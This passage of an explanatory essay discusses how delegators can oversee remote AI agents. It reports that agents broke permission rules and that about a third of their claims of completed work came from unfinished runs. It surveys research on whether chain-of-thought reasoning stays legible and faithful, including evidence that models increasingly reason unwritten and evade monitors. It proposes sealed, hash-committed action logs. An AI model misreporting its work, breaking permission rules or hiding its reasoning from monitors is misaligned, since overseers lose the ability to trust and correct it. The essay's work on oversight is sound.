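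Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the violations weren't shortcuts. A model that broke a permission rule in one run of a case usually did so again in another run of that case. Someone who had seen the steps could have predicted the next violation, but not someone who had seen only the good outcomes.

Better instructions can partly make up for not seeing the process. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route known to follow the rules, the share of runs that met every condition rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The purchasing agent could likewise specify which registers to consult and in what order, but many delegators hire an agent because they don't know the route.

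The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for a record. Of 717 final reports in which the agent clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome.

### Why visible work can still mislead

The records are long, but a model can read them cheaply. AgentPex used about 78,000 tokens and 139 seconds per run, and a thousand runs would cost $19. Deciding what to do about the results is harder. If the purchasing agent had refused work after any violation, it would have refused 83% of Claude's perfect runs, many of them over formalities. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such alerts stop paying attention, and suggest ranking violations by severity.

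An agent's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, may contain a plan or a doubt that no action reveals, but it raises other problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two properties that make this text useful. Legibility means that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage means that it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. Reasoning can have both properties and still be unfaithful. The remote agent might write a clear and complete argument for choosing a supplier when something else determined its choice.

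*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats successful monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. A good monitor can't make up for reasoning that leaves out the relevant step.

Reading an agent's reasoning still adds something to outcome checks. The most direct evidence is probably from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, where monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

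The advantage of seeing the process may be shrinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning showed. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues found in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining (the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text) improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Later training can increase its control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call their two measures imperfect.

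The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded from its tests of models before release that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

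Training might reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that made models' reasoning more useful for predicting their behaviour on three safety benchmarks. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may make the reasoning a less faithful guide to its decisions. Rewarding good-looking answers might also have this effect, because the same parts of the model help to write both the reasoning and the answers.

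A remote agent's vendor may not have the reasoning to show. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. A vendor that rents one of these models could give the purchasing agent a summary at best.

A record of actions avoids several of these problems. If independent software logs which register pages the agent opened, the log is accurate whatever the model wrote or left out. It can't show whether the agent reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, a limit Cao and colleagues also acknowledge in their method. For the supplier table, though, the agent's sources matter more than its reasoning.

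### Records that stay sealed until a dispute

The purchasing agent doesn't have to see everything, or see it immediately. A vendor could keep its records private but commit to them while the work is going on:

1. Software on the vendor's side records each step, such as a page the agent opened and the text it found there. It adds a random number to each record, so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing.
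2. At regular intervals, it hashes the new records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains.
3. It sends that hash to the purchasing agent, perhaps with the status updates that A2A already carries. The vendor keeps the records.
4. If the purchasing agent disputes a row, the vendor hands over the record for that row and the few hashes that connect it to the one it sent earlier. The purchasing agent repeats the calculation to confirm that they match.

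For a batch of 1,000 records, the vendor has to reveal one record and about ten hashes. The other 999 records remain secret.

The seal shows that nobody has changed the record since the vendor sent the hash, but the vendor could still have written a false record or left out a step. Attested software would make both harder. The contract should also count a missing record against the vendor. Otherwise, the vendor could discard unfavorable records and claim to have lost them.

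If the vendor opens records only in a dispute, nobody will check for faults that went unnoticed, so the purchasing agent could also ask to open a random sample after delivery. If the vendor copied a tenth of the rows from an old marketing list, opening the records for 20 random rows, only 2% of the total, has an 88% chance of revealing at least one copied row. Comparing those 20 rows with the register might not reveal the copying.

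Some records will contain trade secrets or another client's data. An inspector whom both sides accept could read these and report only whether the work followed the order. The purchasing agent would then depend on the inspector's competence, but the vendor would have less reason to refuse access.

Sealed records can't prevent harm. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three uses of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A sealed record helps with the investigation, but by then the agent may have already sent an email or made a payment. The purchasing agent still has to require approval before such actions, but the vendor can keep the searches and reasoning sealed.
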